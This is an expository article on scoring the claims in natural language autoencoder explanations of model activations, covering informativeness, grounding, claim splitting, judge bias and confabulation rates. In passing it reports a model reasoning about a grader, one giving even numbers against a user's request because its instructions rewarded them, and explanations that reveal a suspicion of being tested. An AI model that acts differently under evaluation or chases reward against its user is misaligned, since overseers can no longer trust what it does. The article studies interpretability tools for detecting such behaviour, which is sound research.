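# Measuring which claims in an explanation of a model's activations carry information

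## Activation explanations and what it means for a claim to be informative

A language model such as Claude or Qwen reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in much of the research on this subject, an activation holds 3,584 numbers. These numbers encode information from the text so far, and often about what the model will write next. Nobody can read them directly, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have built tools to interpret them.

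In some of these tools, a trained model receives one activation and writes a short plain-English text about it, called an activation explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, mention that researchers already used such explanations for safety work during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. But an explanation contains several statements, some true, some false, and some so general that they would fit almost any text. To know what to conclude from any one of them, a reader first needs to know how the explanation was produced.

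### The natural language autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input into a code and one that rebuilds the input from the code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used English text as the code. Both models in their natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the target model, the model whose activations are under study.

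The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, is inserted at one place in the prompt where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives only the snippets, not the source text, which is what the target model had read up to that point. A learned linear map with a constant shift turns the reconstructor's state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

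Unmodified copies of the target model do badly at this, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation as input in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write that list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

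Reinforcement learning followed. For each activation *h* the verbalizer samples explanations *z*, the reconstructor turns each into an estimate ĥ(*z*), and the verbalizer's basic reward is the squared distance with a minus sign:

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor improves at the same time by ordinary regression on the same pairs. An added Kullback–Leibler penalty reduces how far the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it had after the supervised stage, which helps keep the text readable.

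The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 percent of the error from always returning the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

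The reward and the FVE both compare one vector with another, and neither involves the source text. Wording raises either score only as much as it helps the reconstructor, whether it is true or false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

Activation Oracles are an alternative that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on prompts that contain a question next to placeholder tokens. At an early layer, they rescale each activation to match the size of the oracle's own state at a placeholder, then add it to that state. The roughly one million training examples were questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), yes-or-no classification questions, and requests to predict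 the words just before or after the activation. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability tool. However, it nearly always gives an answer because it was not trained to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles give answers too vague to falsify and confidently make things up when pressed to be specific. The changes to training data in *Building Better Activation Oracles* modestly reduced both problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the question is itself a cue. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian may produce a plausible guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint.

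### Four properties of a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records. A short explanation of such a passage might make the three claims below. The first two come from their analysis, and the third is made up to represent a common type of claim.

> The content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records. The text refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The last phrase is unfinished and needs a continuation.

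The first claim names a theme and is true. The second is false because the passage does not mention the Sillok, the dynasty's official annals, though the mistake is understandable. The third is true but uninformative filler. Texts cut off at random points nearly always need a continuation, so the claim does not help a reader tell which activation the explanation describes.

Sorting claims into true and false would group the third claim with the first, which is a mistake for anyone who wants to learn from the explanation. It helps to distinguish four properties.

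A claim has support when the source text states or entails it, but uninformative claims can easily meet this standard. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the true statements about any activation always include vacuous ones such as "the model is processing text". Denamganaï proposes scoring a statement *c* by −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of activations of which it is true. A statement true of every activation scores zero, and one true of a single activation in a thousand scores about ten bits.

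A second property is presence in the activation, meaning that the vector encodes the fact. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the fact from the vector. A fact can be present without being supported by the source text. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read only the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the explanation at the line break pointed to a second line ending in "rabbit", a word that isn't in the source text. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with the related words, then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, which is decent evidence that the plan was in the activation.

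A claim can also be supported by the text without being present in the activation. For example, a text may give a date that leaves no trace in an activation several hundred tokens later. If a verbalizer guesses that date correctly, its claim about the text is true, but it could not have read the date from the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on the activations behind one released NLA recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist.

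An explanation can also omit a fact that is present in the activation. In Dingeto's synthetic marketplace stories, verbalizers correctly stated certain details only 15 to 26 percent of the time, although the same details were 55 to 72 percent decodable from the target model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons for a gap in an explanation: the information is missing from the activation, it is present but improves the reconstruction too little to earn any reward, or the verbalizer has not yet learned to report it. An auditor who finds no mention of deception in an explanation usually cannot tell which of these applies.

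Grounding, the third property, concerns the reconstructor. Dingeto changes one claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and measures how far the reconstruction score falls:

Δ(c) = score(z) − score(z with c changed)

The claim is grounded when Δ(c) exceeds a set threshold. The score measures the similarity between the true and rebuilt activations, scaled so that chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1. A claim can be grounded without support or even presence. In one marketplace experiment, the reconstruction came to depend on wording about a detail that the story revealed only after the point where Dingeto read the activation. The vector could not have contained information about that detail; the verbalizer and the reconstructor had turned the words into a private code. In the more ordinary reverse case, a true, useful claim comes out as ungrounded. For example,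 if an explanation mentions the Joseon dynasty twice and only one mention is changed, the other may still give the reconstructor enough information.

The last property is the ability to tell activations apart, which always depends on which activations are being compared (the comparison activations). The claim about Joseon records distinguishes the Korean passage from a cake recipe, but it doesn't distinguish two passages from the same chronicle. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a demanding test of this property in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They pair sources such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", then ask a language model who lent the book, first with the right explanation and then with the explanation of the other sentence. The score is the log ratio of the two probabilities the model gives to the correct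 answer. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero, even though it is true.

### How much information a claim carries

The ability to tell activations apart has a standard measure. Let *Y* be some fact about the source text, for instance whether it concerns the Joseon dynasty, and let *A* record whether the explanation contains a given claim. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

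H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fact that is as likely as not has an entropy of one bit, and a fact that is certain has none. The information in the assertion is the uncertainty about the fact minus what remains once we know whether the explanation contains the claim:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose there are 200 explanations, 100 for activations from texts about the Joseon dynasty and 100 for activations from other texts, so H(Y) is one bit. Suppose also that none of the texts mentions the Sillok or contains a proverb. The counts in this table are made up, but the last column follows from them.

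| Claim | In the 100 Joseon explanations | In the 100 others | Information about the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content concerns Joseon records | 90 | 5 | 0.62 bits |
| Text refers to the Sillok (always false) | 40 | 0 | 0.24 bits |
| Text quotes a proverb (always false) | 10 | 10 | 0 bits |
| Last phrase needs a continuation (always true) | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

The Sillok claim is always false, but it still identifies the topic whenever it appears. The calculation depends on which texts a claim appears for. Likewise, if the verbalizer produces a wrong king's name only for texts about that king's dynasty, the name serves as a label for the dynasty. It carries no information about whether the text mentions that king, although a reader would naturally take it that way. The proverb, by contrast, is a false claim that can be discarded.

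Real explanations contain useful false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even false claims were usually related to the context, and they give the wrong king from the right dynasty as a typical case. Lek and colleagues quote an explanation for a sentence that reveals the real name of the performer Jonn Hart, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". But it is right that the sentence gives someone's real full name, and "Ellzell" even ends like "Grizzell". Lek and colleagues do not find this surprising, since training rewards text that helps to recover the activation, whether or not the source supports it.

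The bits in the table are useful only to someone who knows the counts. Someone who reads a single explanation and believes the Sillok claim will be wrong about the text. A high information score is therefore a reason to study when a claim occurs across many activations, but not a reason to believe it.

There is also a ceiling. Denamganaï shows that for any fact *Y* that the source text settles,

I(Y; explanation) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; source text) = H(Y)

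because the verbalizer sees only the activation, and the activation depends on the fact only through the text. Each step can lose information and none can add any. This may seem to conflict with a result of Bazzani and Mossing, who asked the model Qwen3-8B for the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age group of bloggers. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better from explanations of four to eight activations than from the text itself. The explanations cannot have held more about the writer's native language than the essay did. They presumably put it in a form that a small model could use, and it fits this reading that Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone.

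### Identifying an activation without describing it

A text can be good enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector but still describe poorly what that vector does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their central criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to recover an activation, but not whether the text is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the role the activation plays in producing the output.

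The main example is an explanation with two clauses. According to the first, a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". According to the second, this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the vector. If so, deleting the second clause would not lower the score. Replacing the second clause with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstructed vector.

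A second example comes from an earlier experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first describes how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score the two phrases equally, while an intervention like the swap tests how the model reached its answer.

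The argument seems correct as a claim about what a score can establish. It rests on idealized cases, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, and it does not show that real NLAs' statements about a model's purposes are mostly false. Šekrst and Geld also have to account for the edits that changed a model's behaviour. Besides the rabbit edit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of activations from a model that was giving even numbers, against the user's request, because its instructions rewarded them. Steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word was connected to something that mattered for the choice. The reconstruction score does not help determine whether that was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

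Experiments point the same way for simpler claims, those about the text. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Slava Chalnev, who developed a closely related method independently, reports that descriptions led back to the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. Chalnev takes this mainly as a sign that the round trip works, rather than as evidence of good descriptions. Denamganaï found that explanations were good enough to identify a conversation but mostly too poor to check its details. In the test of details, a language model read an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation over up to eight others with one or two details altered. On a scale where 0 means no better than with another conversation's explanation and 100 means perfect, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. Given the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100. When the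 alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the methods that used Qwen's explanations or activations scored between 58 and 74.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, shows an explanation containing the made-up phrase "Wearing my white jacket". It advises readers to look for themes rather than single claims, and to seek independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. The technical paper adds that a specific claim deserves more weight when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. In one of the paper's cases, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. The researchers then confirmed this with an attribution graph, which traces how much each internal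 feature contributes to an output.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed". An auditor can check a sum, but not a model's suspicion that it is being tested or a hidden goal that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of such suspicion in the explanations rose and fell as expected when they steered the model or made the test prompts more realistic. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. The objection goes a little too far, because hidden causes sometimes leave traces elsewhere, though an auditor cannot count on finding them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers later found malformed training data that would account for it.

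Reading for themes can favor claims that are too broad to be informative. The broader a claim is, the more activations it is true of, and the less it narrows down which activation is being explained. The broadest claims are filler, which will recur at one token after another and so pass the test of repetition. A reader who applied the advice mechanically to the Korean passage would discard the Sillok claim, which carried a quarter of a bit in the made-up example, and keep the claim about the unfinished phrase, which carried none.

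## Splitting explanations into claims and building the response table

The counts in the Joseon example were made up. To get real ones, researchers must decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and when differently worded claims from two explanations count as the same. They must also find out which activations each claim is true of, including those whose explanations never mention it. Each decision can change the result, so it is best to write down the rules before looking at any scores.

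### Extracting claims that stand alone

An example from Bazzani and Mossing shows how much it matters how an explanation is split into claims. The source text announces an event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and breaks off just before the Korean Language Program says what it wants to raise awareness of. The explanation opens with a UC Berkeley student organization "promoting Korean language club at Loyola Chicago".

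Taken as one claim, the explanation is false, so 0 of 1 claims have support. It can also be split into three claims: the text promotes Korean language study, the organization belongs to UC Berkeley, and the club is at Loyola Chicago. Only the first has support, so the count is 1 of 3. A splitter that divides too finely might add "an event exists", "a university exists" and "Korean is a language", for 4 of 6. Splitting alone has then raised the share of supported claims from 0 to 67 percent, with no change to the explanation.

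Real splitting methods differ in this way too. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several on the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different factual-precision scores (the share of claims that a reference source supports). Some splitters also add content. Only 86 percent of one method's claims followed from the sentences it had split, and the paper recommends discarding the rest.

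*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a single indivisible fact that is specific enough to be unambiguous, can be verified, and makes sense without the sentences around it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives examples of claims that are split too far or lack context. Splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists" goes too far, while "They acquired the company in 2022" doesn't identify the buyer or the company. *DecMetrics* (2025) requires the list as a whole to cover everything in the original, add nothing, and contain no overlapping claims.

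These rules come from fact-checking, and some of them do harm here. Requiring every claim to be verifiable would remove statements about a model's hidden reasoning, which are a large part of why people read activation explanations. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect precision score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposes counting only unique, informative claims. Dropping repeats makes sense here too, but dropping uninformative claims at this stage would mean guessing which ones they are, and the table is meant to measure that.

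For the same reason, false claims should stay in. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) scores the explanations that language models give for predictions in medicine, psychology and cosmology. Its pipeline merges restatements, then discards claims that the input does not support or that do not explain the prediction, keeping 76.8 percent on average. That filtering suits the paper's purpose, but here it would remove useful false claims such as the one about the Sillok. The paper's quality check is worth copying. Two annotators reviewed each of 35 explanations, which yielded 295 extracted claims in total, and agreement was moderate to substantial.

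The unit also matters if anyone trains on the score. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for clause-level grounding. The reward went up, but an independent audit of single claims found no improvement. Text statistics suggested that training had changed only how the verbalizer merged and structured its sentences.

Counting tokens as well as claims gives a partial check on how much the splitting affects the result. In a Gemma-3-12B NLA that Lek and colleagues trained, 77.8 percent of the assessed claims were unsupported or contradicted, but those claims made up only 44.2 percent of the explanations' tokens. Part of the gap arises because the token figure divides by the whole explanation, including text the judge did not assess. Still, splitting one false sentence into three false claims counts it three times in the claim figure but does not change the token figure.

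### Merging claims into types

A claim that occurs in only one explanation gives researchers almost nothing to count, so they need to group equivalent claims from many explanations into one claim type, which can serve as an item. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this on a small scale when they took the claims in the explanation of a text's final token and looked for each one in the explanations of nearby earlier tokens.

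Bazzani and Mossing gave a more explicit rule in their instructions to a language model judge for reading several explanations of one document. Repetitions of the same meaning count as one claim, as do details that refine one descriptor. Claims with different meanings stay separate, whether they are compatible or contradictory.

That works for guessing one attribute of one author. Across many activations, though, the rule about refining details would merge "the text mentions a Korean king" with "the text mentions King Jungjong", even though a text about another Korean king makes only the first true. It is safer to merge two wordings only if they are true of exactly the same texts. An explanation that names Jungjong then counts as asserting both types of claim, since a reader learns both from it. As a result, the two columns of the table are no longer independent.

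It is harder to decide how broad a type should be. Dingeto's synthetic stories show the trade-off. A program filled in each story's name, place, object, activity and ending from fixed lists, so no judge was needed to determine what was true. The verbalizers stated all five every time. "The story names a place" would therefore appear in every explanation and be true of every story, which makes it filler. A type that names one of the twelve possible places can distinguish between stories, but it is true of only roughly one story in twelve, or about eight in a sample of 100.

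Ordinary web text has no fixed lists, so many specific claims, such as an invented quotation, will occur only once. It seems better to report the number of these claims than to group them under a broad type that makes them look more accurate than they are.

### Hedged, garbled and uncheckable claims

Explanations are often vague. Bazzani and Mossing tried penalizing false claims throughout training, and the resulting verbalizer described the Korean event as involving "Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting". This description is harder to fault than the Berkeley version, but it is also less informative. False claims became rarer, apparently because the text had become vaguer. When they instead applied the penalty only in a final 50 training steps, a judge's vagueness score rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

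A table that treated "likely X" and "X or Y" as equivalent to "X" would hide this. "X or Y" is true of more texts than "X", so it needs its own type. Bazzani and Mossing have their judge record a vague descriptor as the set of options it leaves open. For example, if the options are three historical periods, "Victorian" might cover two of them. "Likely X" can share a type with "X" as long as the table records the hedge, so researchers can count with and without the hedged cases.

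Garbled text is neither true nor false. In the scoring instructions that Bazzani and Mossing used for training, it lowers the score, while claims that cannot be checked leave the score unchanged. In the response table, it is probably best to record that the garbled phrase occurred and leave its truth blank. A nonsense phrase that appeared only for lists of music genres would still help an analyst identify those lists.

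Claims about what comes next or what the model is thinking need similar care. Lek and colleagues label both "not assessed" and exclude them. Bazzani and Mossing also exclude them when measuring accuracy, but during training they check predictions against four continuations sampled from the model, each up to 40 tokens long. No comparable check exists for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". Researchers can still record where such a claim occurs and compare groups of activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with transcripts from tests and from ordinary use.

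Claims that nobody can check must stay blank in the response table and not be recorded as false. If an explanation has four supported claims, four false ones and two that nobody can check, its accuracy is 50 percent when the uncheckable claims are left out and 40 percent when they are counted as false.

### A table for 100 activations

The response table has one row per activation and two columns per claim type, one for whether the explanation asserts the claim and one for whether the claim is true. The truth column matters just as much where the explanation doesn't assert the claim, although the usual fact-check leaves those cells blank.

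This adds work, because a hundred explanations with ten claims each contain at most 1,000 assertions, but if they merge into 200 types, the truth columns alone have 20,000 cells. Many are easy to label, since a cake recipe does not concern Korean history. For the rest, researchers can label a random sample of the unasserted cells and weight it to represent all of them.

In a constructed example that later sections will also use, type A is "the text concerns Korean history" and type B is "the last phrase is unfinished". The sample has 100 activations, many of them from historical texts.

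| Claim type | Asserted and true | Asserted but false | Not asserted but true | Not asserted and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concerns Korean history | 24 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| B: last phrase is unfinished | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Type A is more informative than type B, although type B would score higher on an ordinary fact-check. When an explanation asserts type A, it is true in 24 of 30 cases, or 80 percent. It is true in only 10 of the 70 cases where the explanation leaves it out, or about 14 percent, so a reader learns a good deal from seeing it. Type B is true in 81 of the 90 cases where an explanation asserts it and in 9 of the 10 where it doesn't. Both rates are 90 percent, so seeing type B in an explanation doesn't help a reader judge whether it is true.

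By the formula in the previous section, knowing whether an explanation asserts the claim gives 0.29 bits about its truth for type A and 0 bits for type B. Simple agreement barely distinguishes the two types, because assertion and truth match for 84 activations with type A and 82 with type B.

The truth column serves as an answer key, and answer keys contain errors. In *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) made an answer key for hundreds of classroom polls from lecture transcripts, without looking at how students had voted. They then reread the transcript for the 90 polls on which most students disagreed with the key, and changed the key for 28. Rechecking disputed claims in the same way would be worthwhile, but rechecking only disagreements can bias the key towards the answers under test, so the recheck should also include a random sample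 of agreements.

### Three ways to set the exam

In an exam, students answer items and each student gets a total score. Researchers already apply this scheme to language models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, treats models as the students and benchmark questions as the items. No published study appears to have applied item analysis to activation explanations, so the roles below are a proposal. There are at least three ways to assign the roles of student, item and total score.

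| | (a) Activation table | (b) Candidate table | (c) Reader table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A claim type | One claim from one explanation | A claim |
| Test-taker | An activation, as the verbalizer describes it | A candidate activation | A person or model judging claims |
| Answer | Whether assertion and truth agree | Whether the claim is true of the candidate | The reader's verdict |
| Total score | Number of types on which they agree | Number of claims that fit the candidate | Number of correct verdicts |
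| Question | Does the verbalizer assert this more often when it is true? | Does this claim point to the right activation? | Do different readers judge this claim alike? |

The 100-activation example is an activation table. It evaluates how a verbalizer tends to behave, and its results help a reader decide how much weight to give a type of claim in the next explanation. Its weakness is that an explanation has room for only a few snippets, so it can leave out Korean history without denying it, unlike a student who marks a statement false. The ten activations for which type A was true but unasserted may reflect this lack of space. Asking an Activation Oracle a yes-or-no question about each claim would fill every cell, but the question would give the oracle a cue.

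A candidate table starts from a single explanation. Suppose there are ten candidate passages, including the Korean one that the explanation describes. The claim about Joseon records fits that passage and one other chronicle. The claim about an unfinished phrase fits all ten. The Sillok claim fits only the other chronicle, which cites the Sillok. The correct passage matches two claims and the other chronicle matches three, so a reader who counted matches would choose the wrong text. The Sillok claim was useful for finding the topic, but it is misleading among candidates that share that topic.

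NLA training does not discourage this, because, as Denamganaï points out, its objective compares a reconstruction only with its own target. The choice of candidates therefore matters. Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs like the one about Alice and Bob from sources with similar wording. Their score for telling the two apart rose with training, mostly because the partner's explanation became more misleading. Late in training, compared with no explanation, the right explanation raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 nats, while the wrong one lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. Anyone using a candidate table should therefore report separately how much a claim helps and how much its counterpart misleads. Šekrst and Geld argue that a claim may pick out the right activation every time and still be wrong about what the activation does.

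In a reader table, several people or models judge the same claims on the same evidence. This table is the closest to a real exam because readers differ in skill. It shows which claims are ambiguous and which readers are careless, but it gives no information about the verbalizer unless the claims come with a reliable answer key.

The analogy strains most over ability. In the simplest model of item response theory, the Rasch model, the chance *p* that a test-taker gets an item right depends on two numbers:

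log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is how easy the item is. A higher θ raises the chance of success on every item. This assumption can be roughly right for students, and Sharma and colleagues found one dominant factor behind the poll answers they analysed. Activations have no comparable general ability. An activation from a Korean chronicle makes "concerns Korean history" true and "gives a recipe" false, while one from a recipe does the reverse, and neither is better. In the activation table, θ would at most measure how easy an activation is to describe, and even that may differ between the themes and the names in the same activation.

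Letting some items respond more strongly to ability does not remove the problem, because the test-takers still rank in the same order on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* places test-takers and items in a shared space, where the distance between them also affects the answer. A similar model might suit activations that differ in topic. A simpler option is to drop the general ability and compare activations on one known fact at a time, as the example does with Korean history.

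A second difficulty is that claims can depend on each other. Standard item response models assume that answers are independent once ability is fixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail even for language models with no memory between questions. Claims in one explanation are more likely to violate it, because the verbalizer generates each snippet conditioned on the previous ones. If it names the wrong dynasty, it is likely to name the wrong king too. Ten claims from one explanation are therefore weaker evidence than ten claims from ten explanations, and error estimates should resample whole explanations.

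### Judges that say yes too often

All three designs need a judge to decide which claims are true, and judges can be biased towards answering "True". Among the students that Sharma and colleagues studied, 77 percent answered "True" more often than "False". On average, the students answered correctly 76.9 percent of the time when a statement was true and 64.0 percent when it was false. A language model that labels claims may have a stronger, weaker or opposite bias.

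The effect on the table depends on the kind of bias the judge has. A judge who is equally lenient everywhere makes informative claims look weaker but doesn't make filler look informative. Suppose a judge recognizes every true claim but also accepts 30 percent of false ones. The judge would mark type A true in 86 percent of the cases where explanations assert it and in 40 percent of the others, so the real gap of 66 points would shrink to 46. The judge would mark type B true in 93 percent of both groups, so it would still show no gap.

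A judge that is more lenient towards claims an explanation asserts is a more serious problem. If it accepted half of the false asserted claims but no false unasserted ones, type B would score 95 percent when asserted and 90 percent otherwise, and the difference would come entirely from the judge. The remedy is to show the judge the source text and the claim, but not the explanation, and to mix asserted and unasserted claims at random.

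Planted false claims measure how lenient a judge is. Researchers slip in claims that they know to be false and count how many the judge accepts. Some of the classroom polls worked this way, restating the lecture with a deliberate error to catch inattention. On one such poll, about the meaning of "golden cage", 45 percent of students answered "True". Planted true claims give the opposite error, the share of true claims that the judge rejects. If *s* is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and *f* the share of false ones, the real rate of truth follows from the observed rate:

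real rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With the lenient judge above, the observed 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 14 percent, which is the correct figure for type A where explanations leave it out. The correction's accuracy depends on the planted claims. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 planted claims, the 95 percent margin of error on that acceptance rate is about nine points either way.

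The plants should also resemble the verbalizer's own mistakes. Any judge will reject a claim that a Korean chronicle contains a cake recipe, so plants of that sort would make *f* look too small. A claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty is a better test. Denamganaï's altered accounts are plants of this kind. The wording of a false account may also reveal that it is false, so Denamganaï ran the same test with evidence from an unrelated conversation. For single claims, the equivalent is to give the judge the wrong source text. If the judge still accepts the true claims more often than the planted ones, it is responding to how they are written.

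## Checking each claim against the source text

The usual way to score an explanation fills in only part of the response table. A judge reads the source text and decides whether it supports each claim the explanation makes. The method comes from fact-checking chatbot output. It requires few resources and is good at catching invented names and quotations, but it rewards filler and cannot show whether a true claim came from the activation.

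### How the scoring works

Lek and colleagues apply the method to activation explanations. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the explanation and the source text up to the point where they read the activation. It splits the explanation into atomic claims and labels each one supported, contradicted (the text contains evidence incompatible with the claim) or unsupported (the text neither supports nor contradicts it). Lek and colleagues exclude predictions and claims about hidden reasoning.

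To label a claim "supported" or "contradicted", the judge must quote the exact words it relies on. A program can then confirm that those words occur in the source, and a person can quickly see whether they bear on the claim. If the text never mentions a certain book, the judge will usually label a claim that it does "unsupported" rather than "contradicted", because there are no words to quote.

In the Korean example, the judge would support the claim about Joseon records and quote a line about the dynasty. It would label the Sillok claim unsupported. It would probably support the claim about the unfinished phrase and quote the last few words. Factual precision is the share of assessed claims that have support:

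precision = supported / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

Here it is 2/3. Without the filler it would be 1/2.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and applied to biographies written by language models. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes how a model splits the biography into short sentences with one piece of information each, and an automatic pipeline checks each sentence, for instance against Wikipedia. VeriScore, which followed in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, according to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025). VeriScore also scores recall by comparing the number of supported claims with a preset number that counts as complete.

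Lek and colleagues adapted their judge from these two methods but replaced the outside reference with the source text, which makes the test stricter. For example, an encyclopedia would confirm that the Sillok are the annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the judge should count that claim as unsupported if the passage neither states nor entails it.

Judging claims one at a time can miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. The paragraph gets a FActScore of 100 percent because Wikipedia confirms each fact about one man or the other. An explanation that mixes up two kings in a passage could pass in the same way if the splitter reduced its claims to "the king was exiled" and "the king reformed the army".

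Single facts can also be harder to judge than whole sentences. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested four entailment models, which are classifiers that decide whether one text follows from another. The best one scored 92.38 percent on whole sentences and 91.65 percent when it judged each sentence's atomic facts separately and a fixed rule combined the verdicts. Since 89 percent of the sentences contained only one fact, the loss on the remaining sentences was about seven points if the whole loss came from them. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026), which used images instead of source texts, found that judging facts in isolation was worse than not splitting at all. The loss disappeared when the model received the facts together as parts of one statement.

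The judge in Lek and colleagues' study sees the whole explanation, which should help it check each claim. A judge that fills in a response table must not see the explanation, because it might then favour the claims that the explanation asserts.

### Most claims fail the check

Lek and colleagues report two measures. Assertion risk, which equals one minus precision, is the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted. Confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to such claims. They scored the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and three that they trained with the same recipe.

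| NLA | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 76.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerun | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, rerun | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, rerun | 81.3% | 41.5% |

At best, about one in four assessed claims has support, and for the released Qwen NLA only about one in thirteen does. The explanations are still useful. When a judge saw only the explanation and ten candidate continuations of the source text, it picked the real one at least 96 percent of the time for every NLA in the table.

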